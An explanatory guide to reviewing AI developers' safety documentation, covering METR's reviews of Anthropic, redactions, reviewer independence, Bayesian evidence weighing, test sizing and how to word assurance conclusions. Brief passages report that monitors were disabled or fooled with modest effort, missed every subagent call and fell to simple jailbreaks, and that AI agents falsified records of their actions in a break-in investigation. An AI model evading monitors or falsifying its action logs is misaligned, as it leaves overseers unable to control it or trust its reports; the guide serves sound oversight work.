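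The best evidence on how access affects a reviewer's conclusions comes from comparisons within a single review. In May, METR stated what it would have concluded from the report alone, and the additional evidence made it less worried. In October 2026, the withheld examples made it more worried about monitoring. More information can therefore move a reviewer in either direction, and a developer with a good case may be worse off if it withholds that information.

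A reviewer could make this comparison a routine test by recording a verdict on the public report before reading the private one, a second verdict before seeing the internal data, and a third afterward. The same people would be judging the same models at almost the same time. Their earlier verdicts might influence the later ones, but METR could reduce that by giving each set of documents to a different team.

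A METR researcher testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, according to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026).

### Anthropic's control over the reviews

Anthropic had some control over what METR published each time, but the terms varied.

| Publication | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Check before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
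| September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October 2026 review | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes by METR after comments |
| 5 November 2026 assessment | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a few tests of its own over ten business days.

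A veto can mislead readers even if the company never alters a published review. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews and the developer vetoed the three most critical. Readers would see seven fairly favourable reviews, each with a truthful note that the developer had redacted nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed a review, and it allowed the October 2026 review to be published with severe criticism. Still, the right to veto weakens any inference from the published reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces better terms for the METR team that now has employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto that team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

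Redactions do less harm when the reviewer can describe them. In October 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to any disagreement. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. It asked for a summary of one important passage about how the models differed in capability, and Anthropic added some of the information. In November 2026, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see where the gaps were, but METR said they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

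### Whether METR is independent enough

The more evidence a developer redacts, the more readers must rely on the reviewer's character and circumstances. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

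Anthropic's criteria for an independent reviewer include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation unpaid, which addresses the concern about financial dependence. Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because an organisation that specialises in reviewing frontier developers needs them to keep giving it access.

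METR's published record is some evidence in its favour. It called one report's evidence inadequate and another's far from adequate, and it found that a third section understated the acceleration of research, a week or two before Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall risk level in all five reviews. The reviews alone are not enough to tell whether it did so because the risk really was low or because it was willing to criticise details but not to give the most damaging verdict.

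Gyges' point about authority would hold even if METR had no social ties to the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. METR can inform the public, but it cannot compel the company to hand over a document or delay a model.

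### Whether the evidence should be public

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that readers should have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but not that they have made the right judgement calls on difficult scientific questions. She also doubts that verifying developers' claims is the most useful task at present, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

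Cotra gives three reasons:

- Companies need to know in detail what their competitors do about safety before the industry can agree on standards, and they mostly learn this from public documents.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in the debate. They would bring different incentives, since they stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid progress.
- Outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

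The third reason would partly answer Gyges, because readers who can check the evidence have less need to know who the reviewer's friends are. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts or code from its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic says it keeps some information confidential because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

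The disagreement depends largely on what competitors would learn. Cotra counts it as a benefit that rival companies read each other's reports. That is true if they learn a better way to monitor models, but if they learn how to train models faster, it could increase the danger that the report is about. Anthropic's argument for withholding material is therefore strongest for the data behind the November assessment. It is much weaker for the withheld examples that made its monitoring look worse, unless those examples would show someone how to evade the monitoring.

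Outsiders can't easily judge the argument in a particular case, because keeping training methods secret also protects Anthropic's profits. The redactions would look much the same whichever motive was decisive. One way to address this is to show the evidence to someone who neither competes with Anthropic nor needs its permission. Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none, suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read the full version.

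## Deciding whether to ask for a test

After reading the documentation, a reviewer can give a verdict or ask for more evidence, such as a test. Doctors face a similar choice before treating a patient. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper on software that advises on decisions, says a test should be run if and only if the information is worth more than the test costs. A document review can therefore stop when no obtainable evidence would change the decision, or when further evidence would cost more than it is worth.

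### What a favourable file is worth

A favourable file is evidence of conformity only to the extent that a system that fails the requirement would be less likely to have one. The likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(favourable file | system conforms) / P(favourable file | system does not conform).

If the ratio is 1, the file is worthless as evidence, however thorough it looks. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for using evidence to argue that a system is dependable, gives the example of a program that testers use to judge whether each test result is correct. They trust the program because it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the program's record would be the same whether or not it can handle the new ones, so the record is no evidence that it can.

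This example uses invented figures. Before opening the file, a reviewer gives a system an 80% chance of conforming, perhaps because four in five similar systems did. The reviewer would find the file favourable for 95% of conforming systems and 60% of non-conforming ones. The 60% includes systems whose faults the reviewer would miss. In a later test, 95% of conforming systems and 15% of non-conforming ones pass. The likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the system conforms.

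| Stage | Odds of conformity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 80% |
| After a favourable file | 4 × 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 6.3 | about 86% |
| After a passed test as well | 6.3 × 0.95 / 0.15 ≈ 40 | about 98% |

An unfavourable file would have changed the reviewer's estimate much more. Only 5% of conforming systems have one, compared with 40% of non-conforming systems, so the odds of conformity would fall to 4 × 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.5, a probability of 33%.

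If the provider employs a consultant who can write an equally good file for any system, non-conforming systems also have a favourable file 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that the system conforms stays at 80%. The reviewer may have spent a week reading and still know no more about whether it conforms. It helps to ask how each document would have looked if the system did not conform.

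The 98% figure assumes that the errors of the file and the test are independent, which they may not be. If a provider took its test images from the same badly labelled collection that it described in the file, one mistake could make both look good. In the worst case for this example, every non-conforming system that passes the test also has a favourable file. A quarter of the non-conforming systems with favourable files (0.15 / 0.60) would then pass. The final probability would fall to 96%, and the remaining doubt would rise from 2.4% to 4%.

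Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much confidence to place in software that has been both tested and formally verified against its specification. In one plausible example, adding verification cut the doubt to a third of what it was with testing alone. But an error in the specification can undermine both kinds of evidence, and they found cases where a second, entirely favourable piece of evidence lowered overall confidence. For instance, flawless test results could make an assessor suspect that the means of judging them was broken.

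### What a test is worth

A test is valuable if it prevents a wrong decision. Let *q* be the probability that the system fails the requirement, *H* the harm from approving a system that fails, *D* the cost of turning away one that conforms, and *K* the cost of the test. The test detects a share *d* of failing systems and wrongly fails a share *a* of conforming ones. If the reviewer would otherwise approve the system, the test is worth

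*q* × *d* × *H* − (1 − *q*) × *a* × *D* − *K*,

which is the harm it would avert, less the cost of false alarms and of the test itself. If the reviewer would otherwise refuse, the benefit is that some conforming systems get through, and the test is worth

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*) × *D* − *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H* − *K*.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the equivalent formulas for medicine, with illness in place of non-conformity and treatment in place of refusal.

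Without a test, approving the system is better than rejecting it if the probability that it conforms is above *H* / (*H* + *D*). The table continues the invented example, in which that probability is 86% after the favourable file. Rejecting a conforming system costs €200,000, and the test costs €50,000.

| Harm from a wrong approval | Probability needed to approve | Best choice without the test | Net value of the test |
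|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 33% | Approve | −€47,000 |
| €1 million | 83% | Approve | +€57,000 |
| €3 million | 94% | Refuse | +€53,000 |
| €10 million | 98% | Refuse | −€50,000 |

The test is worth buying when the harm is between about €0.5 million and €5.6 million. Below that range, the reviewer should approve on the documents, because the harm is too small to justify the expense. Above it, the test is too weak to justify its price. At €10 million, even a pass would leave the probability just under the 98% needed for approval, so the €50,000 test could not change the reviewer's decision to refuse.

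Two weak tests can be worth buying together when neither is worth buying alone, so a reviewer who considers one test at a time can miss a worthwhile plan. Suppose a second test is as good as the first and its errors are independent. The reviewer runs it only if the system passes the first, and approves the system only if it passes both. At €10 million, this plan is worth about €33,000 after costs.

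*H* should include harm to everyone affected, such as the applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects. A provider that pays for the test but bears little of this harm will find testing worthwhile less often than a regulator would. This is one reason to give regulators the legal power to demand tests.

An approval usually depends on several claims, and the doubts about each add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The conclusion depended on seven components, so to be 95% confident in it, they needed 99.3% confidence in each, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. They doubt that developers can be that confident in components that involve predictions. The calculation applies when every component must be true. When several pieces of evidence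 support the same claim in different ways, they can increase confidence in it, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

### How large a test to request

Suppose the requirement is that some failure must be rare. A system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

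*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three: after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30.

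To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a reviewer should request at least 299 trials, and to show that it is below 0.1%, at least 2,995 (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). Smaller tests show much less. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods, reports no false alarms in 20 cases, which shows only that the rate is below about 14%.

The reviewer should decide in advance how many trials to run and what happens if one fails. With one failure, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 474 trials instead of 299. A provider that starts again after each failure will eventually get 300 trials in a row without one, even from a system that fails more than 1% of the time.

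The bound is also easy to misuse in the formula for the value of a test. After 300 clean trials, 1% is a pessimistic limit. The expected failure rate is lower, about 0.33% if the reviewer initially considered all rates equally likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds in decision calculations to be cautious may backfire, and recommends drawing on all the available information about the rate instead.

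The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test designers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With ten variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, *n* trials are equivalent to only about *n*/1.9 independent ones. The 300 trials would then be equivalent to about 158, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 2%.

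Rare conditions are a problem even if the trials are independent. If 2% of a chatbot's users write in Polish, 300 randomly chosen queries will include about six in Polish. Six correct answers would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% in Polish. The reviewer should request a separate sample for any condition that matters, because a low overall failure rate can hide a high one in that condition.

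Attackers violate the assumption more, because they look for inputs that work and then reuse them. A model that fails on one prompt in a million could fail every time for someone who has found that prompt. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how strong an adversarial test is. Kaur counts 100 prompts as one trial if an expert chooses each one based on the previous answers.

One such trial can still be strong evidence if the attackers are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team would break 90% of the models that fail a requirement but only 10% of those that meet it. If the team cannot break this model, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 in favour of the model meeting the requirement. If the team would also break 85% of the models that meet the requirement, the ratio is only 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. The reviewer should therefore ask how often the same team broke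 a model known to have the flaw. Kaur found that developers routinely build such models but almost never report this figure.

### Options between reading and full testing

The cheapest step is to ask a targeted question, such as which version of the model produced a certain result. In the invented example, suppose this question exposes a third of the non-conforming systems that have favourable files, and every conforming provider answers it satisfactorily. A satisfactory answer then raises the probability of conformity from 86% to 90%. If a wrong approval would do €600,000 of harm, that answer lowers the value of the €50,000 test from about €11,000 above its price to about €10,000 below it. A reviewer should therefore ask such questions before requesting a test.

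Raw logs let a reviewer recount a reported result and see which cases failed. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. For four of the 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A reviewer could count them from the logs.

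But logs can be incomplete or false. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they could not query the OpenAI model involved and had to rely largely on records. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Using AI models to help read the material also cost about $400,000.

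In a witnessed run, the provider's staff operate the system while the reviewer watches. This makes it hard to invent results, and the reviewer can check the model file's hash to rule out a different version of the model. The provider may still choose easy inputs, so the reviewer should bring some inputs too. Rules published by IECEx and IECEE, two international certification schemes for electrical equipment, describe four stages of trust in a manufacturer's laboratory. Outside testers first run every test themselves, then watch every test, then watch selected parts, and finally choose which tests to watch. A reviewer who has never dealt with an AI provider before and accepts its test report without watching any tests is trusting it more than the last of these stages allows.

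Rerunning one reported result shows whether the provider's procedure produces the published number. The reviewer should choose the result after receiving the file, so that the provider cannot prepare only that one. Small differences are normal. If a system is 90% accurate and each run uses 500 new cases, two runs will differ by up to 3.7 percentage points about 95% of the time. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each prompt 20 times with different random seeds and settings, and recorded whether the model refused. A single run matched the majority verdict for only 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. A rerun should repeat each prompt several times, or compare overall rates rather than individual answers.

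A reviewer who can do a little testing should test the claim that the verdict depends on. In its pilot at Anthropic, for example, METR found that the monitoring missed every call to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, and that simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) reliably fooled the monitors even after a warning about the attack. Small tests are best used to look for counterexamples like these, because a few successful attacks are enough to refute a claim that monitoring is reliable, while a few failed attacks would support it only weakly.

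### When no test is possible

If nobody has built the system yet, the reviewer can judge the design and specify the test that the finished system must pass, including the number of trials and the threshold. Kaur recommends registering such choices in advance. Any approval can then be conditional on the result.

The review can stop if the system has been retired and it no longer matters whether it conformed. It does still matter if, for example, a rejected job applicant is suing over a decision the system made. Logs of the system's past decisions are then better evidence than a rebuilt copy, which may behave differently from the original, as the rebuilt EmoPy may have done.

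Sometimes a test is possible but could never be large enough. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 trials, even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds that the true rate is half as high. For such harms, Kaur wants developers to state that clean tests cannot certify the model and to name the other evidence they rely on. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that when trials may not be independent, the amount of testing needed may be infeasible unless other evidence rules out the pessimistic explanations for a clean result. That evidence can come from documents, such as a record of how the testers drew their sample.

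A reviewer should refuse to give a verdict when it would depend mainly on what they believed before opening the file. With the same favourable file as before, a reviewer who started at 50% would reach 61%, and one who started at 95% would reach 97%. If approval requires 83%, they would reach opposite verdicts. A reviewer can quickly check for this by trying a range of starting points. If good data on similar systems narrow the range enough, a verdict may be possible.

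Giving a number anyway can be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster. Before the launch, engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. For most evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest rough grades such as low, medium and high.

Someone may still have to decide whether to put the system into use. In the example with €10 million at stake, the right decision was to withhold approval even though the system probably conformed. With €100,000 at stake, approval would have been right even if the probability of conformity were only 50%. A reviewer who declines to say whether a system meets a requirement can therefore still give the decision-maker what they need by explaining how much the answer matters and which test would settle it.

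## Wording the conclusion

Wording can make a conclusion stronger or weaker than the reviewer intended. In the summary of its October 2025 review, METR called the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "low". It later called the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low", which was closer to Anthropic's own claim. The difference hardly mattered in 2025, but in August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low. The two phrases now mark separate levels, so someone comparing METR's reviews over time could misread the earlier summary. Reviewers can avoid this by choosing one term for each level before they start writing.

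A conclusion should also cover only what the reviewer examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. For instance, auditors might find that a company controls its flagship product well but never look at internal tools with broader permissions. Similarly, a finding about EmoPy's network does not cover the step in RIOT that centres the visitor's face.

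### Three verdicts for each requirement

The reviewer can give one of three verdicts on each claim:

- "Supported by documents" means that the documents contain good evidence for the claim and nothing of similar weight against it.
- "Contradicted by documents" means that they contain good evidence against the claim and nothing of similar weight for it.
- "Not determinable from documents" means that they neither support nor contradict the claim, because the evidence is missing, weak or in conflict.

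These verdicts only work for definite claims, which Cotra complains AI companies seldom make. If a provider claims only that its model is "safe", the reviewer should report that the claim is too vague to assess. A verdict of "not determinable" would wrongly suggest that another document could settle it.

A reviewer who can only choose pass or fail has to count each undetermined claim as one or the other. Suppose a hiring tool must meet ten requirements, and the documents support six, contradict one and leave three open. The provider could report nine passes or six, depending on how the reviewer counted the open ones. A buyer could not tell from either number that three requirements still need evidence. A fail could also lead the provider to redesign something that only needed a test.

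Some decisions require a single answer. If the system must meet every requirement, its overall verdict is the worst verdict on any single requirement. From worst to best, the verdicts are "contradicted", "not determinable" and "supported". The hiring tool's overall verdict is therefore "contradicted". If the provider fixes the one known fault and documents the fix, the verdict becomes "not determinable". A pass-or-fail scheme that counted "not determinable" as a pass would then approve the tool.

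A missing record can lead to two different verdicts. If the law requires a test report and the file has none, the documents contradict the claim that the file is complete, and the provider has failed that requirement. The claim that the system is accurate is still not determinable, because an untested system may be accurate. METR separated these questions in May 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic about the risk but found the report's evidence inadequate.

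Refusing to hand over a record is more suspicious than not having one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The strength of the inference should depend on how often providers refuse even though their systems conform. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer gives a system an 80% chance of conforming, and that 30% of providers whose systems fail would refuse to share a certain test report, compared with 10% of those whose systems conform. After a refusal, the odds of conformity fall from 4 to 4 × 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 1.3, a probability of 57%. That may be a good reason to withhold approval, but the reviewer could not fairly write that the system fails. The report should record the refusal and the reason the provider gave.

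### Three findings about EmoPy, rewritten

The two papers on certifying EmoPy contain findings that their evidence does not fully support. The table restates three of these findings as definite claims and gives a verdict on each.

| Published finding | Claim that the evidence can address | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system "performs well enough within its defined scope" (Autischer and colleagues) | EmoPy's standard network recognises anger, fear, calm and surprise better than a program that always answers "calm" | Supported by documents. The developers report 56.37% accuracy on validation images, and the simple program would score about 31%. The reviewers did not run the network. |
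| Fairness is "not certifiable without significant further improvements" (Autischer and colleagues) | The documentation defines fairness metrics and the groups to compare | Contradicted by documents. The available sources define neither. This finding does not show that the network is biased. |
| Testing revealed a serious reliability problem that EmoPy's documented accuracy had hidden (*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*) | The average confidence of the model in RIOT is close to its accuracy | Not determinable from documents. No source reports that model's confidence. A rebuilt network had an average confidence of about 27%, but it may differ from the original. |

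The first change replaces "well enough", which had no threshold, with a comparison to a simple guess. The new version is a much weaker claim, but a reader can check it. It also makes clear who measured the accuracy and leaves out RIOT, whose model is unconfirmed.

The original fairness finding implies that the system needs improvement, but the documents show only that the file needs improvement. If the developers defined the groups, ran the comparison and found no important differences, they might not have to change the network. The new wording is also harder to dispute, because a provider could rebut it only by producing the missing definitions.

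The third change corrects which system the finding is about. The testers measured a rebuild of the original model, so their result is only a reason to look for the original and test it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have standard ways of wording a conclusion to match the work behind it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* applies to subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. It defines two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts.

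For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For a technical file, the opinion might read, "In our opinion, the documentation contains, in all material respects, the information that Annex IV requires."

For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion. The conclusion takes a negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the documentation lacks information that Annex IV requires." ciferi's guide *What is limited assurance?* stresses that limited assurance is a different type of engagement with its own threshold for evidence, and that the assurance must still be meaningful.

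Readers learn little from negative wording, such as "nothing has come to our attention", unless they know how hard the reviewer looked. Suppose again that a system has an 80% chance of conforming, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer would notice a problem in 30% of non-conforming systems, finding nothing raises the probability of conformity to about 85% (odds of 4 / 0.70). If the reviewer would notice a problem in 90% of them, it rises to about 98%. The reviewer could truthfully use the same wording in both cases, so a list of the checks has to accompany it.

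The negative form is also unsuitable when there was nothing to examine. Nobody had documented any robustness tests of EmoPy, so a statement that no robustness problems came to the reviewers' attention would be true but misleading. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who cannot get enough evidence gives either a qualified conclusion, which makes an exception for the affected part, or a disclaimer, which gives no conclusion. A practitioner who finds a serious and widespread misstatement gives an adverse conclusion. The disclaimer corresponds roughly to "not determinable" and the adverse conclusion to "contradicted".

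Different parts of a review can justify different levels of assurance. *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016) describes hybrid reports, in which accountants provide both reasonable and limited assurance on a company's social responsibility disclosures. A reviewer of AI documentation could similarly write a positively worded conclusion about the contents of a complete file and a negatively worded one about the test results in it. But a reviewer who borrows this wording without following ISAE 3000, including its rules on ethics and quality control, should not claim to provide assurance under that standard.

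### Assurance levels for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI companies. The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, whatever it is, so they could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The table paraphrases the paper's example conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | Example conclusion | What the auditors could miss |
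|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, queries to several versions of a model, some non-public information | In three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, deeper access to systems, extensive internal documents, interviews | They reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas they did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
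| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to models, records and staff | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous monitoring, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

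At AAL-1, auditors may claim they found no glaring problems with a particular system. They may comment on the company's processes only as applied to that system, and the conclusion soon goes out of date. The cyberattack example stays within these limits because it states the duration and type of access and what the auditors found. Concluding that "the system cannot assist with cyberattacks" would exceed them.

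A documentation-only assessment falls below AAL-1, which includes running the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. That is a little generous, since METR had tested the models only for other projects. METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section, which relied on a single internal document, would not qualify. Reviewers who work only from documentation should write that they did no testing and leave out the AAL label.

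Assessors should also be careful with the phrase "limited assurance", because its meaning depends on the scheme. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant can give limited assurance about a document without running any software, whereas an AAL-1 audit involves tests for dangerous capabilities.

The higher levels are mostly aspirations. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as apparently infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

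### Whether readers notice the difference

Careful wording is wasted if readers ignore it, and there is some evidence that they do. In an experiment on assurance reports, readers could not distinguish limited from reasonable assurance unless the reports contained contrasting statements explaining how the levels differ. The rules at the time required such a statement only in limited assurance reports, and under those rules only readers who knew more about assurance could tell the levels apart. When both types of report contained the statement, less informed readers could as well.

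The standard phrases do not work by themselves, but a plain explanation helps. The experiment concerned accountants' reports, and readers of AI reviews may behave differently. Still, an explanation adds only a sentence or two, and a reviewer can attach a contrasting statement to every finding, including the favourable ones: "This finding relies on the developers' test results. A stronger finding would require running the model on images from the installation."

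Many people will see only the headline. The Associated Press dropped METR's restriction to "well-specified tasks" when it reported how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Reviewers can make such omissions less likely by putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the result. For example, "On the developers' own validation images, the network was right 56% of the time" is harder to misquote than the same result with the caveat in an appendix.

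The provider may also write its own summary of the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the auditor then attest that the summary is fair, which gives the auditor a chance to restore any limits the summary left out before it is published.

### What to declare at the top of the report

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, system cards in late 2025 sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and often omitted details of the evaluators' methods. METR's recent reviews are a better example because they begin with the terms of the work.

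Jurkovic and colleagues open their October 2026 review with two short paragraphs. In one, on scope and access, they explain that they relied on one internal report and did not have the employee-like access Anthropic had announced for METR five days earlier. Readers of that announcement might otherwise have assumed that the reviewers had examined the company from inside. In the other, they set out Anthropic's rights over the review, say whether it used them, and state that METR did not change any of its conclusions during the company's review.

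In November, METR opened its assessment by disclosing how much Anthropic had redacted. It could disclose this because its terms allowed it to report whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Reviewers should negotiate such terms before they start, because a provider that dislikes the result has little reason to grant them later. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, so that a developer cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

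The date of the version reviewed matters as much as its redactions. METR (2026) stated that its two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered the versions of 11 February and 3 March. It promised an updated review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion.

A documentation-only report should make nine declarations, preferably on the first page.

| Declaration | Example |
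|---|---|
| The version of the system and the date of the documents | METR's October 2025 review covers the version of Anthropic's report that METR received on 26 October, two days before publication. |
| The documents seen, and who supplied them | In May 2026, METR listed a version of Anthropic's report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. |
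| Relevant documents not seen | The reviewers found no record of which trained model RIOT used. |
| Questions left unanswered | It is unclear whether a later step in EmoPy converts the network's outputs into probabilities. |
| Assumptions | RIOT used EmoPy's standard network without changes. |
| The absence of testing | The reviewers did not run the system or choose any test inputs. |
| The reviewer's ties to the provider | A few METR staff had commented informally on drafts of Anthropic's 2025 report before the official review began. |
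| Redactions, and whether they mattered | In October 2025, METR found that the only redactions material to its assessment concerned growth in computing and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. |
| Changes that would void the conclusion | The finding lapses if the provider retrains the model or uses a different camera. |

Ties to the provider include shares, fees, past jobs and unpaid advice. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that these limits may be too low for frontier AI, where there are few companies to audit. Whatever the limit, a reviewer can publish the percentage and let readers judge. A reviewer who works unpaid should still mention any hope of future access.

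The reviewer can work out what would void a conclusion by asking which changes to the system would make the evidence irrelevant. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a certificate specify the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on, and what kind of change requires a new assessment. For a chatbot that retrieves documents, the list should include the document collection it searches and its system prompt.

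A reviewer who cannot run the system cannot notice such changes, so the conclusion should also have an expiry date, and apply until then only if the provider agrees to report every change on the list.
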